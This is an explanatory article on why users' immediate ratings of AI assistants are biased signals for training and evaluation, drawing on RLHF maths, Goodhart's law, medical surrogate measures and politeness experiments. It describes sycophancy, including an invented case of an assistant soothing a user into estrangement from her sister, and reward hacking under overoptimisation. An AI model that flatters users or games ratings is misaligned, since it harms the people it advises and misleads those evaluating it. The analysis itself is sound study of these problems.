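# Immediate user ratings as a biased signal for training and evaluating AI assistants

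## What immediate ratings are and how they reach a model

An immediate rating is a user's judgement of an AI assistant's answer or conversation, given during the conversation or directly after it. It may be a click on a thumbs-up icon, a choice between two draft answers or a few survey questions at the end of a chat. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI use these ratings to train models and as evidence that one version of a model serves people better than another. Both uses assume that users' immediate ratings reflect how well the assistant served them.

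For example, a woman might quarrel with her sister about money and describe the quarrel to an assistant while still upset. The assistant tells her that her anger is understandable, that her sister crossed a line and that some distance would be healthy. She feels better and gives the reply a sincere thumbs-up. Over the next few days she does not call her sister, who takes the silence as a judgment on her. A week later the two are no longer speaking, which the woman never wanted. The company has a record of the thumbs-up but not of her lasting outcome, meaning how she fares days, weeks or years later on the matter she sought help with.

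The case is invented, but replies like it are common enough. They are examples of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Plenty of soothing answers are also good advice, but a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish them from sycophantic ones.

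### Four forms of rating

The lightest form is a thumbs up, thumbs down or emoji on a single answer. Ordinary users give these reactions unpaid, and rarely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love Reaction", a heart the user adds by pressing and holding the message. Users are also more likely to react at some points in a conversation than at others. Meta's engineers observed in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and clicked it on the concrete answer that followed, or at the end of the conversation, where pleasantries are common.

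In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most people who do this for training data are paid. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces, working from long written instructions, now generate the datasets for the most popular models. Ordinary users also make these choices when ChatGPT shows them two drafts or when they visit a public comparison site. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that the raters for HH-RLHF, an early and widely used Anthropic dataset, were crowdworkers playing the part of users. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no middle option, then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training.

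A rating depends partly on who gives it. A paid annotator who reads about the sisters was not part of the quarrel and gets no comfort from the reply. But annotators work to instructions and under time pressure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy. Neither kind of rater knows what happened a week later.

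Surveys at the end of a chat collect more detail. Researchers mostly give them to study participants, though companies can also give them to customers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had participants rate their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "Overall, I found the AI chatbot to be helpful" and "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot." *Mind the Style* (2026) used a longer questionnaire, a 19-item inventory of communication satisfaction originally designed for conversations between people. Its total score ranges from 19 to 133.

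A mood rating differs from these because the person reports on themselves, not on the assistant. The researcher asks how distressed the person feels, say from 0 to 10, before and after the conversation, and takes the difference. A fall from 7 to 4 looks much more like an outcome than a thumbs-up does, but the person still gives the second rating minutes after the last message.

### From rating to behaviour

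The woman's click is stored with many others and can change the assistant only through a later round of training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people prefer. Lambert divides it into three stages. Developers first take a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of questions and good answers, so that it replies like an assistant. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings or preferences. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

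The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Suppose the soothing answer to the quarrel scores 1.5, and one that sympathises but suggests phoning the sister scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that a rater picks the soothing answer. The probability would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and about 0.88 if the gap were 2.

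Fitting works in the other direction, from choices to scores. For each recorded choice, the developers compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater took the soothing answer and 1.31 if the rater took the other. The developers then adjust the reward model to make the average penalty over the whole dataset as low as possible. If 73 raters in 100 chose the soothing answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 73/27, again about 1.

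The predicted probability that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding a point to every answer's score changes no probability, so leniency affects a pairwise comparison only when raters extend it to one kind of answer more than another. If 100 raters would split evenly on the quality of the advice, but one answer's warmer tone wins over ten who would have chosen the other, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the fitted gap becomes 0.41. Better advice that produced the same split would give the same gap, so the two causes can't be told apart from the number alone. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains more generally that the score reflects whatever features of an answer the raters actually used, and calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

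Thumbs and hearts need a different treatment because each rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare. Han and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a user would add a heart to a message. They used a million messages from live conversations, each labelled by whether it had received a heart, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that these rare cases would influence the training. Without two answers to the same prompt, differences between conversations can be mistaken for differences in quality. *CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply.

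In the last stage, the assistant produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Han and colleagues sampled four answers at a time and ran on the order of 10,000 such steps. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what its raters saw. If this penalty is missing or too weak, the result can be reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent.

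User ratings are seldom the only reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several weighted signals, and Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Much of the newer training doesn't use human raters to score answers. In one approach, which Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers against a written principle, and its judgment replaces the rater's. In another, an AI grader applies a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result.

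How much weight human ratings still carry in the newest models is not public. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI-generated preferences as low in noise but biased. This only compares the two sources, so human biases could still be large enough to matter. Ratings probably count for more in some areas than in others. A program can verify a proof or run a piece of code, but a person or a model has to decide what good advice about a sister contains.

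### Ratings as evidence

Ratings are also used to evaluate models, including models that were never trained on them. Companies usually do this with A/B tests, giving a new version to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in these tests. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a difference in thumbs-up rates can be attributed to the model, but it doesn't establish what a higher rate means.

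Using one signal for both training and evaluation is especially awkward. Han and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant partly on predicted hearts, then tested them on live users by counting hearts. A rise in hearts confirms that the training raised the rate of hearts, but it is not independent evidence that people were better served, because anything that distorts hearts distorts both the training target and the test. The Meta team had also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week, which supports hearts as a predictor of continued use.

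Leaderboards rank models from different companies. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the rankings, and that a Bradley-Terry model turns them into scores, with an adjustment for style. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, first place stood at 1527 points, second at 1520 and twenty-second at 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet. If the points follow the usual convention from chess, where a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the twenty-second model in about 56% of decisive votes. A stylistic habit that won six more votes in every hundred would close that gap. The paper *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's own public arena, lists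 two other possible biases. Some voters may not read both answers before voting, and a faster reply may seem more reliable to them.

Academic studies of chatbots use ratings in the same way when they compare versions by participants' reports of helpfulness or mood. If a study has no follow-up, its conclusion about benefit is based only on those reports.

### Sources of error

Demand characteristics are cues in a study or survey from which people can infer what answer the people running it want. The question "How much did our assistant help you today?" contains one, because it assumes that the assistant helped. The concept comes largely from Martin Orne's work on psychology experiments.

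Politeness bias is the tendency to give a kinder rating when the party being rated, or someone linked to it, asks for the rating. It arises from reluctance to be rude and does not require the rater to guess the hypothesis being tested.

Selection bias distorts ratings when the people who choose to rate differ from those who do not. The difference can be large. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire used an assistant daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Their satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly (means of 3.83 and 3.50), but that comparison included only 20 of the people who stopped early. Selection can therefore be severe without changing the average much, though a small sample cannot establish whether the average has changed.

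Expectation effects occur when people's prior beliefs change how they feel afterwards or the standard they judge by. Someone who trusts that a chatbot will help may feel relief for that reason alone. Rising expectations, by contrast, lower an assistant's ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Arena between pairs of models whose versions had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. The same voters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This stability is a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute verdicts when ratings come from different months.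 It also shows that a biased rating does not always produce a wrong ranking.

The last source of error is the gap between momentary relief and lasting outcome, which can arise even when users report their feelings accurately. The woman in the opening case was alone with her phone. Nobody had hinted at an answer, she was not sparing anyone's feelings, and she accurately reported that she felt better. She would have given the same answer to a better-worded question that evening. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that single-session ratings are weakest for harms that build up over time, such as regret, hardened beliefs and over-reliance, and that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it.

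## Theory: when raising a rating lowers the benefit it stands for

A biased rating does harm when it changes a decision, such as which version of an assistant a company releases or which answers become more common in training. A bias can be large and leave all these decisions unchanged, or smaller and reverse one. It matters a great deal whether the assistant's own behaviour can increase the bias.

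### Constant and differential bias

If every user adds one point to a rating out of politeness, an assistant that deserves a 3.2 will average 4.2, and the company will overestimate its quality. But if another version averages 3.9, its score includes the same extra point, so the first version's lead of 0.3 is accurate. A constant bias like this distorts absolute scores without affecting comparisons. It also does no harm in training on pairwise choices, which depends only on the differences between scores. On a real five-point scale, however, users who would have given a 5 anyway can't add the extra point, so good versions would look more alike than they are.

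A differential bias favours some answers over others. Let *w* be the warmth of an assistant's replies, from 0 for curt to 2 for gushing, and let the lasting benefit be

B = 2*w* − *w*²

Some warmth helps, perhaps because people take advice more readily from someone who seems to understand them, but too much leaves too little room for the advice. The benefit rises from 0 at *w* = 0 to a peak of 1 at *w* = 1, then falls back to 0 at *w* = 2.

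Suppose users also enjoy warmth for its own sake, so that the rating is B + *w*, or 3*w* − *w*². Its slope, 3 − 2*w*, is zero at *w* = 1.5, so the best-rated assistant has a warmth of 1.5 and a benefit of 0.75. If users enjoy warmth twice as much, the rating is B + 2*w*, or 4*w* − *w*², which peaks at *w* = 2, where the benefit is 0.

| Warmth | Lasting benefit B | Rating B + 1 | Rating B + *w* | Rating B + 2*w* |
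|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The constant bias in the third column does not move the peak. With either of the other two biases, a company that compares versions at *w* = 1 and *w* = 1.5 will release the worse one. The loss of benefit depends on the size of the differential bias. If the rating is B + *kw*, for any *k* up to 2, it peaks at *w* = 1 + *k*/2, where the benefit is 1 − *k*²/4. The loss is therefore only 1% of the possible benefit when *k* is 0.2, but 25% when *k* is 1.

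The rating and the benefit both rise with *w* until *w* = 1. For five replies spaced evenly from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1, the correlation between the benefit, B, and the rating, B + *w*, is 0.99. A researcher with those data could reasonably call the rating an excellent measure of benefit for the replies the assistant already gives. Training, however, moves the assistant toward other replies. From *w* = 1 to *w* = 1.5, the rating climbs from 2 to 2.25 while the benefit falls from 1 to 0.75.

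Who chooses to click can also bias ratings, even if every click is accurate. Suppose an assistant helps the user in 600 of 1,000 chats. If 5% of the helped users click thumbs-up and 1% of the rest click thumbs-down, the company receives 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. The ratings are then 88% positive, although the assistant helped in only 60% of chats.

As long as the two click rates stay the same, this distortion preserves rankings. A version that helped 700 users would get 35 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, or 92%, and would rightly rank higher. But a warmer version might help only 500 users, while its friendliness raises the thumbs-up rate among them to 8% and lowers the thumbs-down rate among the others to 0.6%. It would get 40 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, or 93%, and rank above the version that helped 700.

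### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well when people make it a target.

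*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfect. The highest-rated replies owe part of their score to luck or leniency, so they are less good than they look, though usually still better than average. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held, as when warmth passes 1. Causal Goodhart involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when a system actively manipulates the measure.

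Even a rare kind of answer can cause quality to fall as the reward is raised. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards, which mix quality with an irrelevant feature, are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward. Because that output is rare before training, reward and quality still correlate positively in the ordinary data.

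How far training exaggerates a bias follows from a formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In an idealised version of RLHF with the usual drift penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes. Take the earlier case of a warmer tone that splits raters 60 to 40, a score gap of 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by 1.5. An assistant that gave this answer half the time before training gives it 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. A modest majority among raters has become almost uniform behaviour. The shift is small, however, if the assistant hardly ever gave the warmer answer to begin with.

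Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. They used factual questions where the user hints at a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others. The same training signal can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. These questions had known answers, so the share for personal advice could be quite different.

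*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows the full rise and fall. A learned scorer picked the best of N candidate answers, and the researchers checked its choices by execution. The scorer's score kept rising with N, but true performance peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048. When the researchers used execution to choose the answer instead, performance rose steadily to 0.83. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence in training, where high scores accompany real quality early on but superficial features dominate later.

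Excessive optimisation doesn't always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If very large errors are rarer than very large benefits, the measure remains worth pursuing, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. If flattery can raise a rating higher than excellent advice can, the very highest ratings will mostly go to flattering answers.

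### Surrogate measures in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with surrogate measures, which are quick measurements used in place of outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. Tumour shrinkage, for example, is used in place of survival. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the surrogate was extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which were associated with later death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats. Investigators gave one of the drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, according to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

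In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, for a surrogate to be valid, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve a prediction of the outcome once the surrogate's value is known. Researchers can test this by regressing the outcome on both treatment and surrogate; the treatment's coefficient should be zero. The ratings in the warmth example don't meet this criterion. If the rating is B + *w*, a score of 2 corresponds to a benefit of 1 when the assistant's warmth is 1, but to a benefit of 0 when its warmth is 2. Predicting the benefit therefore requires knowing which version of the assistant produced the score.

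A surrogate that passes the test can still mislead. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, point out that even in a randomised trial, other factors can influence both the surrogate and the outcome, because the surrogate is measured after treatment begins. This can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

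*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a numerical example originally about heart drugs. The same numbers can describe an assistant, with satisfaction after the chat as the surrogate. Suppose 30% of users have a serious problem. If they leave satisfied, they act on the advice and 98% of them do well; if they leave dissatisfied, none do well. The other 70% have a minor problem, and 98% or 99% of them do well whether or not they leave satisfied. A new version raises satisfaction from 2% to 99% among users with minor problems but lowers it from 98% to 79% among users with serious ones.

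Overall satisfaction then jumps from 31% to 93%. Satisfaction itself helps people, and making everyone satisfied instead of dissatisfied would raise the share who do well by 30 percentage points. Yet the share who do well falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the gains in satisfaction went to people whose outcomes hardly depended on it. The drop is concentrated among the dissatisfied, 97% of whom do well with the old version but only 10% with the new one, because most of those who are still dissatisfied have a serious problem.

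The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns into questions for anyone assessing a surrogate. One is a mismatch between the people whose surrogate improves and the people who need the improvement. Another is that the treatment harms the outcome directly, without passing through the surrogate. A soothing reply could do this by making a user feel better while also encouraging her to avoid her sister. The third is that some other factor explains the link between surrogate and outcome. For example, people with mild troubles may rate their chats highly and also recover quickly, whatever the assistant tells them.

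*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must have outcomes at least as good as those of other people, the treatment must not make high surrogate values less common at any threshold, and treated people must fare better than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The last condition is hard to check from ratings alone because it concerns outcomes under the new version. Yin and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require those outcomes, provided the treatment works entirely through the surrogate and researchers know how strongly the surrogate affects the outcome. To rule out the paradox, that effect must exceed a threshold. In the satisfaction example, the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the paradox remains possible.

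Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that VanderWeele considered evidence from several trials the most effective safeguard. For assistants, that would mean running many A/B tests that record both ratings and lasting outcomes, then checking whether the versions that raised ratings also improved outcomes. A correlation between ratings and outcomes across users of a single version is much weaker evidence.

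### Experienced and remembered feeling

A survey at the end of a chat can also misrepresent how the chat felt. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish instant utility, the pleasure or distress a person reports in the moment, from remembered utility, the person's later judgement of the whole episode. They compare remembered utility against total utility, which sums instant utility over time. The sum follows from a few assumptions, including that a neutral stretch adds nothing and that improving any moment never makes the whole worse. It implies that the order of good and bad moments doesn't matter. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions this neutrality about time on philosophical grounds.

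Memory follows a different pattern, the peak-end rule. The average of how an experience felt at its most intense moment and at its end predicts the later judgement well, and duration has little effect. In one study, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and rated the total pain afterwards. The peak-end average correlated 0.67 with that rating, and the length of the procedure only 0.03, even though procedures averaged 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13.

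In an experiment with cold water, a longer trial left a better memory than a shorter one, even though it contained all the same pain and more. Each of 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Among the 21 people who had felt the pain ease, the average pain rating fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds, on a scale that went up to 14. If 8.5 was also the peak, the average of peak and final pain was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one.

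By the same logic, an assistant that wastes twenty minutes but finishes with a warm send-off could receive a better survey score than one that was moderately useful throughout. The evidence for the rule is strong in general. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large effect, greater than that of duration. The rule is less certain for ordinary conversations with an assistant, most of which are more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that peaks and ends influenced how 1,889 people judged their daily lives, but the strength of the influence depended on how the question was worded. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which average feeling best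 predicted people's judgements of a whole day, and endings had little effect.

Correcting for peaks and ends would give a better record of how the conversation felt, which is still not the lasting outcome.

### Users with inconsistent preferences

People also do things in the moment that they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a wish for more may refill the bowl while the guest hopes someone will move it away. The paper's mathematical model of online platforms divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

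The user goes through items such as posts or videos one at a time. After each, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but system 1 carries on with probability *p* each time, a quality of the content that the model calls "moreishness". While system 2 is interested, an item is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W* in time the user could have spent elsewhere. The expected benefit and length of a visit are then

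benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after that.

Take *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.5. With no moreishness, a visit lasts two items and brings a benefit of 2. At *p* = 0.5, it lasts three items and the benefit is 1. At *p* = 2/3, it lasts four items and the benefit is 0. If *p* rises any further, system 2 expects a loss and the user stops coming. A platform that tracked only visit length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

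Moreish content can also be better. If *v* rises with *p*, for example as 2 + 2*p*, the benefit climbs from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and visits lengthen from two items to three. Beyond that point, visits keep getting longer while the benefit falls. Visits are longest at *p* = 0.84, where they last 7.4 items and the benefit has fallen to 0. The warmth example follows the same pattern, in which the measure and the benefit rise together at first, but raising the measure too far lowers the benefit.

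The model describes engagement and applies only partly to ratings. Someone who stays too long can still rate the visit poorly, because a survey question gives them a chance to answer with system 2. Tapping a heart on impulse is more like eating another chip, because it involves little deliberation. The model doesn't cover the woman who quarrelled with her sister, because she had no inner conflict when she gave her thumbs-up. She lacked information about the following week, which more self-control would not have given her.

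Users who do recognise the conflict could in principle correct the signal themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user who wants calm music for work has to engage less with the tracks that hold attention longest, so that the recommendation algorithm learns to offer something else. Similarly, a user of an assistant would have to withhold a thumbs-up from a reply that felt good, which is hard for someone who is upset.

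Platforms could also measure longer-term outcomes. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe how recommender systems moved from clicks and likes toward long-term retention, but this often missed harms such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. Measuring later helps only if the measurement concerns the user's life and not just continued use of the product.

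### Is the user's present judgement the only legitimate standard?

All these arguments compare ratings with a benefit that somebody has to define. A critic may object that adults decide for themselves what serves them, so if a user calls an answer good, a company should not call it bad because of an outcome the company chose. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to exercise power over them against their will.

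The critic is right that theory alone cannot supply the standard. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the long-run self is the real one. Kahneman and colleagues say their measure applies only after a separate value judgement that experience is the relevant criterion. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between cultures. Anderson and colleagues accept that even an opt-in mode aimed at well-being would leave some paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people.

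But a user's judgement during an experience can differ from their judgement afterwards. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in for about a minute longer than medically necessary for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, and patients would have preferred to have the instrument out. Afterwards, those who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. Respecting the patient's judgement doesn't settle whether the extra minute was an improvement, because that judgement changed. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, concludes that doctors who prolong the procedure without telling patients are unacceptably paternalistic, despite the likely benefit to health.

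The objection also confuses the right to decide with the ability to predict. The woman has every right to decide whether to call her sister, but her thumbs-up recorded only that the reply seemed good to her before she could know where it would lead. The reply failed by her own standard, because she never wanted the break. A company could respect her judgement by asking her again a week later, which is the idea behind training on hindsight feedback. Her later answer would also be an imperfect measure of the reply, because the sister might have stayed angry whatever the assistant wrote.

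Treating a click as a personal choice also ignores its effect on others. Once the click enters the training data, it influences the replies that other people receive, and they may want something different. The sister is affected too, and nobody asks her for a rating.

The objection is strongest when the user wants only the experience itself. If someone asks for a joke or a bedtime story, a pleased reaction is nearly conclusive evidence that the response was good. The objection also holds when a user knows what advice would involve and asks for sympathy instead. An assistant that secretly steered that user toward self-improvement would be overriding a decision that was the user's to make.

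## Experiments on politeness, expectation and pleasing the asker

Researchers can measure bias in ratings by having people rate identical things under different conditions. If two groups use the same program and one group rates it higher, the program's quality can't explain the difference. Experimenters have varied who asks for the rating, who made the product and how it is labeled. Some of the biases they found are large and others are close to zero.

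### Orne's good subjects

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people who agree to take part in an experiment will do almost anything the experimenter asks. When his team asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they typically replied "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically replied "Where?" to the same instruction.

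The team then looked for a task so dull that people would refuse it. Each participant handed over their watch and received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, participants followed instructions on a card to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still continued for hours, and said afterwards that it must have been something like an endurance test. Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had only three or four people.

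Orne's explanation was that participants want the study to succeed. They try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, then act as a "good subject" would. The cues they use, called demand characteristics, include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne noted that if a researcher gives the same test twice with a treatment in between, any student can see that the researcher expects a change. A study that asks people how distressed they are before and after talking to a chatbot has this design.

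According to the review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, Orne thought people complied with cues largely unconsciously, and he later widened his definition to include cues that influence "self-reported experience" as well as behaviour. He also suspected that cues work best when they are clear without being obvious. People who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may try too hard to be honest, which can push the results the other way.

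### Politeness to computers

Students usually describe a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when someone else does. In 1999 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published a test of whether people are polite in this way to a computer that asks about itself. Their participants were 30 Stanford undergraduates with plenty of computer experience.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment and describes the procedure in detail. The computer first acted as a tutor. It presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and participants marked how much they already knew about each. It then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test, scored it, and displayed praise for its own teaching after each question, in phrases such as "this computer performed extremely well."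 Participants believed that the computer had chosen the facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same facts and questions, and the computer told everyone that they had answered the same eight questions correctly.

Participants then rated how well each of 21 descriptions, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm", fitted the computer's performance. Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. Those who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 on the other computer. Ratings on paper were also lower. Answers given on the same computer varied less from person to person, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 2.5. The researchers took this as a further sign of politeness, because honest opinions tend to differ more than white lies.

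Nass and his colleagues ran the experiment with a computer that only displayed text and again with one that spoke, and found the same pattern. The text version had no face and never called itself "I". Participants denied that they had been polite. The researchers concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a living creature, usually a person, and had not had time to adapt. The result became the foundation of a theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

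Heyselaar's figures for the original study imply a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in where people fill in a form. The small sample may be part of the reason. With ten people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a real but modest effect would either have been missed or have looked much larger than it was. The experiment also can't show whether the computer's self-praise raised its ratings, because every participant saw it.

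Heyselaar followed the original script with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, of whom 74 gave their ratings on the computer they were rating and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7 on a nine-point scale, with average standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1. Given the sample size, the true difference probably lies between about 0.4 standard deviations in one direction and 0.3 in the other. That rules out an effect close to the original in size, but not a small politeness bias.

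Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, when Nass's team collected the data, few people had seen a computer behave socially. Heyselaar also cites other studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

This list was drawn up after the results were known, and a robot in 2021 may not have been less of a novelty than one in 2016. Enthusiasm for new gadgets can't explain the original result either, because it should have raised the ratings on both computers. To explain that result, novelty would have to make people treat the machine as someone whose feelings could be hurt. That is possible, but testing it would require running the same experiment with an old and a new technology side by side.

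Another explanation Heyselaar raises is that people today may assume all computers share data through the cloud, so those who moved to the next room may have been polite as well. A group that answered on paper would have helped test this, but Heyselaar left it out because the original paper had warned that paper and screen might produce different answers anyway.

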